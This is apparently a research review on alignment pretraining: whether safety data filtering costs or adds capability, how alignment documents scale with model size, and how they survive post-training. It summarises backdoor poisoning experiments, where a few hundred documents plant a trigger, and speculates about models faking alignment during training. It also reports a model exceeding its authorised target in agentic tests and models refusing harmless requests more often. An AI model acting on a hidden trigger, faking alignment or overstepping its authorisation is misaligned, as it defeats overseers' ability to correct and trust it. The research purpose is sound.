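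Another commenter objected that in RLHF, human raters reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. A model rewarded only for helpfulness would probably be at least as capable, so the harmlessness part still has a tax. The essay's writers replied that the capability gain is integral to how RLHF works. But the commenter's comparison is the right one for measuring a tax, because a developer who doesn't care about safety can use the helpful-only version.

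Two other replies concern what counts as a tax. The first is that if a developer knows a cheaper way to improve capabilities, money spent on alignment is a tax even when it improves capabilities somewhat. The second is that a safe version of very powerful AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one, even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average.

Applied to pretraining, the claim could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that filters for high-quality text help partly because they remove harmful text. It could also mean that safety documents teach useful skills, as a commenter suggested when proposing large synthetic datasets about human values, or that customers find a safer model more useful, whatever its benchmark scores.

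### Why quality filters raise scores

A fixed compute budget limits how many tokens a model of a given size can train on. The web has more text than most budgets can cover, so developers have to choose which text to use. A quality filter replaces pages that teach the model little with pages that teach it more.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested such choices by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of differently filtered text, with two seeds for each version. They used a classifier, trained on a large language model's ratings, to select educational pages from their 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus. The resulting subset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, and models trained on it did far better on MMLU and ARC. A looser threshold keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*,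 DCLM's filter keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 1% of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb and DCLM are both drawn.

Which filter is better depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu models scored higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which resemble school exams. The DCLM models scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. DCLM contains more conversational text.

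### How much harmful text the filters remove

General cleaning leaves much of the harmful text in place. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify 3 million web pages and found toxic content in 4.1% of Common Crawl and 3.9% of FineWeb, even though FineWeb's cleaning includes a blocklist of adult sites. The share was 2.1% in C4, which drops any page containing a word from a "bad words" list.

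An educational filter probably removes more pornography and abuse, since these rarely resemble teaching material. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, relied on this and did not apply its toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu or to a similar subset of DCLM. But educational text can also be dangerous. Such a filter should keep a clear article on how viruses spread, for example, and Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in 77% of FineWeb-Edu documents. DCLM's filter also leaves in much of the text that alignment pretraining is concerned with. Tice and colleagues' keyword list for AI flagged 9.3% of their DCLM data.

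Removing toxic text can explain very little of the gain in benchmark scores. Even if the educational filter removed every toxic page in FineWeb, those pages would make up only about 4% of what it discarded (treating shares of pages as shares of tokens). If toxic text teaches a model nothing useful, replacing it with ordinary text would be like training on 4% more tokens. This would lower the loss of a model trained on 550 billion tokens by about 0.002 nats, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

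Li, Chen and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts barely changed their models' average benchmark score. This is evidence that toxic text doesn't actively damage a model's abilities. If it did, the effect could be larger.

Some effective filters are unrelated to harm. Penedo and colleagues tested several of C4's rules separately, and the largest increase in HellaSwag scores came from removing every line that does not end in a punctuation mark.

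The best evidence that a safety filter can raise scores comes from *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus whose developers trained classifiers to detect hateful and sexual text. Removing the flagged text raised the HellaSwag score of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A strict threshold (removing 29% to 35% of the text) generally worked better than a loose one (removing 5.5% to 7.3%).

The strict threshold discarded any text that a classifier gave more than a 0.04% probability of being hateful or sexual. If about 4% of web text is toxic, most of what it removed was harmless. The classifiers were trained on online comments, so at that threshold they may have mostly been separating casual writing from formal writing, which would make them quality filters in practice. They were not just duplicating Dolma's existing quality rules, however, because the two kinds of filter overlapped very little in what they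 removed.

### A control that separates harm from quality

To find out whether removing harmful text improves capability, a developer could train three models on the same number of tokens, each after removing an equal amount of text in a different way:

1. **At random.** This shows the effect of having a smaller corpus to draw from.
2. **By quality alone.** Remove the lowest-quality pages among those that are harmless.
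3. **By harm alone.** Remove harmful pages whose quality scores match those of the corpus as a whole.

If removing harmful pages improved capability no more than removing random ones, the pages' harmfulness would not explain the gain. Training a fourth model with both the safety and quality filters would show whether safety filtering improves capability further for a developer who already filters for quality.

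The random version matters because a sensible-looking filter can make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages across the whole archive, which eliminated about 90% of the text from a 2013 snapshot. They then removed duplicates within the discarded text and found that a model trained on it performed better than one trained on the text they had kept from that snapshot.

The effect would be hard to detect on ordinary web text. Only about 4% of the pages are harmful, and the expected effect of 0.002 nats is close to the difference that changing the random seed can produce. A corpus with 25% harmful text would raise the expected effect to about 0.018 nats, under the same assumption that harmful text teaches nothing.

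Existing studies each include part of this design. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared a quality filter with random selection, using 172 billion tokens, and the filter improved results on eight common tasks. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences slightly harmed performance, as did removing the same number of harmless ones. Longpre and colleagues tested quality and toxicity filters separately, but the filters removed different amounts of text.

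### When unfiltered text wins

Quality filters are useful because compute is limited. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), tested what happens when it is not. They judged each dataset $D$ by the lowest loss that any amount of training on it could reach:

$$L^*(D) = \min_{N,\,T} L(D, N, T)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens, which they call a pool, and applied five filters to it.

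| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

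They then trained models of several sizes on each dataset, often repeating the data many times, and measured their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters. At 330 million parameters and above, it beat all five filtered datasets after enough training, and the crossover came earlier in larger models. As compute increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best, even though more than 70% of it had failed the English filter and the test texts were clean English.

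The unfiltered pool still did better when the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens. They ran this check because DCLM-Baseline had left only about 14 million tokens of this small pool, which could have explained the first result.

Even adding junk text on purpose did little lasting damage to large models. The researchers added either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words in random order. At 330 million parameters, models trained with the scrambled pages overtook the model trained on ordinary text alone after about 11 billion tokens, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as ordinary text. Scrambled pages still show which words tend to occur together. But they made the models worse at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the text is scrambled.

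### From small pools to all of Common Crawl

The researchers next varied the pool size from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, with RefinedWeb as the only dataset compared with unfiltered text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the smallest pool, three passes through a 2-billion-token pool and ten through the largest. For an 80-million-parameter model, it did so with the smallest pool but not with the largest. With larger pools, unfiltered text therefore needs larger models and disproportionately more training to overtake RefinedWeb.

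Extending this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in DCLM's collection gives a crossover at about $10^{30}$ operations. The researchers got similar answers whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations use the same measured crossovers and describe very different training runs. With $10^{30}$ operations, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and pass through the data 42 times if trained on 600 tokens per parameter, but about 170 trillion parameters if limited to four passes. Both calculations also extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times as large as any the researchers tested.

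Current models are trained with far less compute than that. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost $10^{27}$ operations. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) attributes this estimate to the research group Epoch AI. The projected crossover is about a thousand times higher. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs would reach $10^{30}$ operations in four to five years.

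Mohri and colleagues note that synthetic data could delay the crossover by giving developers more clean text. They also tested only one type of network and did no post-training. But the crossover came early in small pools, so it may already matter for languages or subjects with little available text.

### What this means for safety filters

Safety filters remove far less text than these quality filters. RefinedWeb discards 87% of the pool, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' classifier-based filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. Removing so little should have only a small effect on general ability, but whether it helps or hurts could depend on scale. In a compute-limited experiment, removing harmful pages lets the model train on more of the better ones. A much larger run may have plenty of compute but too little text, so the small capability gain may become a small loss because the filter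 removes pages the model could have learned from.

Mohri and colleagues did not test a safety filter or measure how their models behaved. However, they do offer a simple theory of when any filter helps. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training text relevant to a question supports the correct answer, and that a large model's confidence in that answer equals $p$. If a filter keeps a fraction $k_{\text{right}}$ of the supporting text and $k_{\text{wrong}}$ of the rest, the loss on the correct answer falls by

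$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{k_{\text{wrong}}}{k_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong text than of the right text. Even then, it may help little on most subjects. The researchers used a language model to judge web pages that shared keywords with MMLU questions. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. That makes $p$ about 0.92, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss on those answers by only about 0.08 nats.

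Safety filters often remove accurate text. A paper on modifying viruses may be dangerous because it is accurate, and removing it makes the model worse at answering questions on the subject. But if the "correct answer" is the behaviour the developer wants, stories about AI systems that deceive people support the wrong answer, and removing them should help. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect filtering to improve a model's behaviour, but no reason to expect it to improve general abilities.

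### Does safety data teach useful skills?

Safety documents could plausibly teach a model something useful, because many show an AI system weighing options and explaining its choice, and refusal conversations give practice in answering questions. But the amounts typically used are too small for a broad improvement. If synthetic documents replaced 1% of 550 billion training tokens, and each synthetic token taught the model as much as ten ordinary ones, the loss would fall by only about 0.005 nats. Gains on a narrow skill or a particular test format are more likely.

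Maini and colleagues used much more data, with over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Their benchmark average was 0.7 points higher with safe and rewritten text than with unmodified data. Adding refusals and moral lessons removed almost all of that gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety data in general builds skills.

The gain of 0.7 points could also be chance, since each recipe had only one result. If each benchmark score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the gap between two nine-benchmark averages has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Large gaps would be more common if the seed tended to raise or lower several scores together.

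Even a reliable gain might not come from the safety content. Llama 3.1 8B, which did the rewriting, is nearly five times as large as the model being trained, so the smaller model could have benefited from clearer writing or from Llama's own knowledge. To test this, a developer could have Llama rewrite the same amount of harmless text in the same formats. Rewriting also took about half as much compute as training. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using that compute to train on more ordinary text would have lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats.

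The other reported gains are no more convincing. Sam and colleagues found an improvement from starting early, but most of it came from one benchmark. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding positive documents during midtraining raised the average score slightly with filtered data but lowered it with unfiltered data. Li, Tang and colleagues' safety labels slightly raised the instruction-following score but slightly lowered the average on six general benchmarks.

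Minder and colleagues came closest to a proper control for extra content by replacing their value-based comments with plain summaries. A similar replacement could test a claimed capability gain, but their models trained with comments showed no clear gain on general benchmarks, so there was none to test in this case.

### Are safer models more useful to customers?

A model can become more valuable to customers without becoming more capable. People strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though InstructGPT scored lower on several benchmarks. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* illustrated a positive tax with two imaginary versions of GPT-4. The base model is often hard to get work from but occasionally brilliant, and its professional-looking code sometimes contains deliberate back doors. The version trained with RLHF reliably writes beginner-level code without them.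 Many customers would choose the RLHF version, even though its alignment tax is plainly positive.

Developers already advertise safety as a practical benefit. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that users can delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence in its judgment. On a test of difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers who let a model operate a computer have good reason to value that. But the two models differ in many ways besides safety, so the comparison cannot show how much of the new model's value comes from its alignment, or whether pretraining contributed to it.

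The commercial argument also applies to only some kinds of safety. Customers benefit directly when a model stays within its instructions. Most gain nothing when it lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and some lose a little if the filter also removed useful biology. Customers may also find refusals annoying, as another commenter on the essay pointed out. To measure how much customers value alignment pretraining, a developer could give identical post-training to two models, one with alignment pretraining and one without, let customers use both for their own work without knowing which is which, and record which one they choose.

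## How the benefit changes with model size and amount of data

No published scaling law for alignment pretraining predicts how much safer a given amount of alignment text will make a model of a given size, or how much text is needed. Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size and say it is unknown how such interventions scale. Several studies found that filtering training data removes more of a model's knowledge of a subject as models get larger, but removing knowledge is a different task from instilling a disposition.

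Three questions about scale are easy to confuse:

- Does the same dose have a larger effect in a larger model?
- As the training corpus grows, does the dose have to grow with it, or will the same number of documents do?
- If the gap between treated and untreated models shrinks at scale, has the treatment failed, or has post-training made both models safe?

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their argument is one reason to expect pretraining to matter more at scale.

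Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model trained on several datasets has to compress them all with limited capacity, and it does best overall by favouring the largest. Suppose that dataset 1 is the pretraining text, dataset 2 is the much smaller alignment data, and a developer then fine-tunes the model on a little unrelated data. Under certain assumptions about how often different texts occur, the theorem gives

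$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to dataset 2, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, so $k$ is about 140. Further fine-tuning should therefore erode what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning on the order of 140 times as fast as what it learned before post-training.

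In the first of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each at three points during training. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers always produced a lower loss than the reverse, which suggests that moving a model back to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. But two of the 27 differences were smaller than 0.001, and the differences showed no trend with model size. The difference was larger in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than in the 7-billion-parameter one in only four of nine comparisons.

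They then fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had trained on more good examples deteriorated faster at first. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and then levelled off more. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as its pretraining data increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

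These results fit the theory, but the effect of size has a simpler explanation. Larger models learn most things from fewer examples, so they would pick up bad behaviour faster even if nothing pulled them back towards pretraining. A better test would start with a model pretrained on text about good behaviour and check whether it drifts back towards that behaviour. Ji and colleagues did not train such a model, and they leave measuring whether elasticity increases with size to future work.

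If elasticity is real, it could help alignment pretraining, because a model would drift back towards what it learned in pretraining. But in the theorem, a dataset's influence on the model depends on its relative size. If the corpus grew while the number of alignment documents stayed fixed, the model would have less tendency to return to what it learned from them.

### How untreated models change with scale

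The benefit of a treatment is the difference between a treated model and an untreated one, so it can grow just because the untreated model gets worse. Held and colleagues measured how risky behaviours change with scale in their 255 base models, which had no added alignment text or post-training. They used 154 sets of test questions from Anthropic, grouped them into five kinds of risk, and recorded the average probability that each model assigned to the risky answers.

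With more training compute, answers that favoured self-improvement, influence or self-replication became more likely, but answers that favoured scheming or incorrigibility (resisting correction) did not. With DCLM, the web corpus that Tice and colleagues also used, the probability of incorrigible answers fell by 0.29 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the probability of scheming answers fell by 0.06 points. With two other corpora, the changes in these probabilities ranged from a fall of 0.39 points to a rise of 0.02.

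These trends are small. Even if the steepest continued through a millionfold increase in compute, the probability would change by less than 2.5 percentage points. The largest model used only about 1/230 as much compute as a run by Tice and colleagues, so these results would miss a change that appears only in more capable models. Still, the split between the two groups means a developer can't assume that all misaligned tendencies grow with scale, or that a safety measure tested on one tendency will be equally needed for another.

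### The same documents in four sizes of model

The best direct evidence on the effect of model size comes from Baines and colleagues, who midtrained models of 4 billion to about 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping charter. In their test, a model assigns crews to voyages. The charter lists criteria for choosing crews, such as skill and recent workload, and never mentions price. The competing motive is to choose the cheapest crew.

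The researchers trained some models on synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on synthetic documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and control models on the same amount of unrelated text. They mixed the synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. After some general instruction training, they gave every model 8,192 example assignments in which both motives favoured the same crew, then tested the models on assignments where the motives conflicted.

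The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew, in percent. The first number in each cell is for the model trained on charter documents, and the second is for the control. The table omits one pair of GLM-4.5-Air models that used an earlier training recipe.

| Dose in tokens | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
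| 1 million | 11 / 12 | 18 / 21 | – | – |
| 5 million | 11 / 10 | 39 / 29 | 48 / 40 | – |
| 19 million | – | 49 / 18 | 46 / 32 | – |
| 50 million | 12 / 9 | 65 / 22 | 62 / 26 | – |
| 190 million | – | – | 75 / 43 | 90 / 37 |
| 1 billion | – | – | – | 89 / – |

The documents had no clear effect, at any dose, on how the 4-billion-parameter model interpreted ambiguous example assignments. The model was capable of learning the behaviour from examples, since it followed the charter about 95% of the time when the assignments themselves favoured it.

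Above that size, larger models did not clearly benefit more from the same amount of data. Training on 50 million tokens of the documents raised charter-following by 43 points in the 12-billion-parameter model and 36 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. With 190 million tokens, the increase was 32 points in the 27-billion-parameter model and 53 points in GLM-4.5-Air, but GLM-4.5-Air comes from a different developer and differs in more than size.

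Each cell comes from a single training run, and scores can vary a lot between runs. The four 27-billion-parameter controls scored between 26% and 43%, although they differed only in how much unrelated text they were trained on. A 7-point difference between two model sizes is well within that 17-point spread.

The amount of data mattered more than model size, up to a point. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the effect grew from zero at 1 million tokens to 43 points at 50 million. In GLM, increasing the data from 190 million tokens to 1 billion made no difference.

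Other studies found effects in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, such as the 3-billion-parameter model that Minder and colleagues trained with first-person comments, so there is no universal minimum size. The size at which a treatment starts to work probably depends on what the model has to learn and how directly post-training uses it.

### A few contrary examples

The effect of the charter documents nearly disappeared when 164 (2%) of the 8,192 example assignments favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's. The table shows how often, in percent, the two larger models chose the charter's crew after different midtraining and fine-tuning. The doses are 190 million tokens.

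| Model | Midtraining documents | 2% of examples favour profit | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Profit | 3 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Unrelated | 10 | 43 | 85 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Charter | 5 | 75 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 0 | 5 | 38 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 5 | 37 | 77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 13 | 90 | 92 |

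When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the choice of midtraining documents changed how often the models followed the charter by 63 points for Gemma and 85 for GLM. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the differences were only 2 and 13 points. Baines and colleagues made heatmaps of the same comparison for three models, varying the midtraining dose and the amount of unambiguous fine-tuning data. In all three, changing the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than changing the dose, even over a wide range of doses. After midtraining on a billion tokens of charter documents, GLM still followed the charter only 17% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit.

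The 2% figure makes this result sound slightly worse than it is, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and gave the model no information about which one to follow. The 164 contrary examples were the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, and they all favoured profit. But most of the documents' effect also vanished with a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. That mixture was evenly balanced, so the documents could have decided which motive the model followed.

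The one exception was GLM trained on profit documents, which still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time after fine-tuning in which 2% of examples favoured the charter, compared with 9% for the control. No smaller model showed this effect, so resistance to contrary examples may increase with size. It may also be easier to preserve a motive that the model already leans towards, since the control chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew after ambiguous fine-tuning.

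A developer might not notice the damage from talking to the model. After fine-tuning with the contrary examples, GLM could still recite the charter, and it endorsed following rules over profit about as often as before. But in its actual choices, it now abandoned the charter more often as the charter's crew got more expensive.

### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers hope that alignment documents will teach behaviour that they cannot demonstrate in post-training. To test this, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that covered only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, while the midtraining documents covered all seven. This time, all the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter.

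The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. On assignments that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the rate of following the charter from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The improvement was smaller in both models when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them.

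Worked examples also accounted for much of the documents' effect on motives. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens of the usual documents, about half of which contained worked examples, raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. The same number of tokens without worked examples raised it to only 37%. The effect therefore depends on more than the number of tokens, and a scaling law fitted to one kind of document might not apply to another.

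In a second setting, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4 and increased the amount of document training in proportion to model size, up to 200 million tokens for GLM. Fine-tuning on examples that used half of the language's rules made models of every size follow the other half less often. The fine-tuning therefore undid some of what the documents had taught, which is worse than weak transfer.

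The benefit also depends on the kind of post-training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example answers on a 26-billion-parameter model that did not reason before answering, the charter documents made a difference of only about 8 points.

The experiments also include one of the few checks of capability near 100 billion parameters. After 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, GLM's MMLU score was almost unchanged, its instruction-following score was slightly lower, and it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Adding such documents at this scale therefore risks little capability, but developers can't count on much benefit if the post-training data contradicts them.

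### When a result does not carry over to another size

A method that works at one model size can fail at another because its settings no longer suit the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that did not reliably carry over to the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models in the same family.

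Researchers midtrained a model on 300 million tokens of documents describing how AI systems may misbehave in a special context, marked by an invented word, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in that context. Outside the context, the model misbehaved 17% of the time on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts without the special midtraining.

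The researchers suspect that the method is sensitive to training settings. If so, a comparison across model sizes is hard to interpret unless they tune the settings separately for each model, which requires many more runs. The failures at 30 and 550 billion parameters would then not show that the benefit rises and then falls with size.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give the best reason to think a fixed number might be enough. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. In their main experiment, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

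They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds for each configuration. They trained half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding 250 malicious documents created the backdoor at every size, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

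Larger models learn from fewer examples but also read more ordinary text, so a constant number could mean that two effects cancel out. One way to separate them is to write the smallest effective dose as

$$d^* = k\,D^{s} N^{-q}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $k$ is a constant. If $s$ is 0, the needed number of alignment tokens does not depend on the size of the corpus. If $s$ is 1, the developer needs a fixed share. The exponent $q$ measures how much less a larger model needs. When $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, a constant dose shows only that $s$ and $q$ are about equal. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and this made little difference. For backdoors, $s$ therefore seems to be close to 0, at least over that fourfold range.

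A backdoor is unusually easy to teach in this way because its trigger appears in no other document. Ordinary text neither confirms nor contradicts what the model has learned about it. But text about AI systems is common. The keyword filter of Tice and colleagues removed about 46 billion tokens from a 500-billion-token corpus, although many of those documents may mention AI only in passing. If alignment documents have to compete with this text, more of them will be needed as the corpus grows.

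Another result from Held and colleagues suggests that a kind of text's share of the corpus matters. They tested their models on ten regional varieties of English, and the models improved faster with compute on varieties from countries with more English speakers online. The result is about how well models predict text, not how they behave, but it is a case where models gain more from scale on a kind of text that is more common in the corpus.

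Tice and colleagues got nearly as much benefit from 500 million tokens late in training as from ten times as many spread throughout. The model had already trained on all the ordinary text about AI by then, so the added documents' share of the whole corpus can't be the only thing that matters. The number of documents added late may need to grow only with the amount of text that follows them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German, which is consistent with this.

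The backdoor experiments show that a few hundred documents can affect a model's behaviour even when mixed with large amounts of ordinary text. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They also don't show that any fixed number of documents could give a model good character.

The difference becomes large in a modern training run. The table extrapolates the two doses that worked for Tice and colleagues (0.5 billion tokens late in training and 5.5 billion throughout) from their 550-billion-token run to a 15-trillion-token run. The middle row assumes $s = 0.5$, and the table ignores any effect of model size.

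| How the dose grows | Late dose | Dose throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens ($s = 0$) | 0.5 billion (0.003%) | 5.5 billion (0.04%) |
| Square root of the corpus ($s = 0.5$) | 2.6 billion (0.02%) | 29 billion (0.2%) |
| Fixed share ($s = 1$) | 14 billion (0.09%) | 150 billion (1%) |

The largest dose, 150 billion tokens, is 300 times the smallest, but a developer could still afford it. It would cost about $75,000 at the roughly $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid for some of their documents. Replacing 1% of a 15-trillion-token training set with this text would raise the loss by only about 0.0002 nats by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, even if the model learned nothing but alignment from it.

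Variety would be harder to achieve. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 positive documents on average for each of 2,671 test questions. To reach 150 billion tokens, they would need about 77,000 documents per question, or 27 times as many questions. If the extra documents mostly repeated the same few thousand dilemmas, they might add little.

### What a smaller gap would mean

In a small model, Tice and colleagues found that alignment pretraining reduced the misalignment rate after post-training from 34% to 9%. Suppose the rates in a much larger model with better post-training were 4% and 1%. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 3, but the treated model would still misbehave only about a quarter as often as the untreated one. Reporting only the gap would make the treatment look almost useless in the larger model.

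A gap can also close because both models behave badly. In GLM, the charter documents raised charter-following by 53 points after ambiguous fine-tuning but by only 8 points after the 2% of contrary examples, when neither model followed the charter often. The treatment failed in that case, whereas in the invented example post-training had left the treatment less to improve. Researchers therefore need to report both models' rates as well as the difference between them.

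Even if the rates are equal after post-training, alignment pretraining may still have helped. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model might pick up a misaligned goal early in post-training, realise that it is being trained, and pretend to be aligned to keep that goal. A model that starts post-training closer to the intended values might be less likely to do this. They have not tested the idea, and a test that the model recognises could not confirm it, because a model that was pretending would also do well.

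Some versions of the argument are easier to check. If pretraining provides a safer starting point, a treated model should need less post-training than an untreated one to reach a low misalignment rate, or should keep that rate longer when both are fine-tuned on the same contrary data. Baines and colleagues ran a fine-tuning test of this kind, and the advantage mostly disappeared. However, they introduced their documents late in training, so values learned throughout pretraining might still last longer.

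### What a scaling law would require

The closest result to a measured scaling law is for post-training. Canale estimated how much compute it takes to correct faults in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky stated dispositions, the compute grew as $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. Each training example takes about ten times as much compute in the larger model, which implies it needed about 30% as many examples.

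That is encouraging, but the growth was steeper among the larger models. Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast the effort grows in large ones. The exponent describes corrections to a finished base model and can't be used to choose a pretraining dose.

A scaling law for alignment pretraining would need experiments that vary model size, the amount of ordinary training text and the dose of alignment text separately, because these can have different effects. In Held and colleagues' work on regional English, increasing model size alone changed the gaps between varieties, while increasing training text alone left them almost unchanged. Most of the studies described here increased size and data together, or changed only one of them.

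Four model sizes, three amounts of text, four doses including zero, and three seeds would take 144 runs. If each run used at most $10^{20}$ operations, together they would need at most about 13,000 chip-hours at the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' training, less than one of their 20,000-hour runs. But a compute-optimal model trained with $10^{20}$ operations has only about 0.9 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues saw no effect from their charter documents at 4 billion parameters, so a law fitted to such small models might have predicted that the documents would never work.

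## Whether the benefit survives larger post-training

Developers are scaling up post-training as well as pretraining, and most of the evidence for alignment pretraining comes from models that had little post-training. The advantage that Tice and colleagues measured survived post-training, but that post-training made up less than 1% of the training tokens and included no reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used a tenth of the tokens in the post-training recipe for OLMo 3, an open model, and left out reasoning training and RLHF. O'Brien and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and then post-trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, whereas its normal post-training includes 7 million reasoning examples.

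Ji and colleagues' theory implies that pretraining's influence depends on how much larger it is than the training that follows. If so, heavier post-training should weaken that influence. Two large developers tested this in 2026, with nearly opposite results. OpenAI found that the benefit of alignment pretraining mostly did not extend to realistic tasks, while Anthropic found that it lasted through reinforcement learning.

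### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved ones. The third version, the baseline, skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions. It left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

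On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than in the original experiment, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which resemble the training documents less. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the aligned model and the baseline stayed level or fell slightly. The misaligned model's score rose and then fell.

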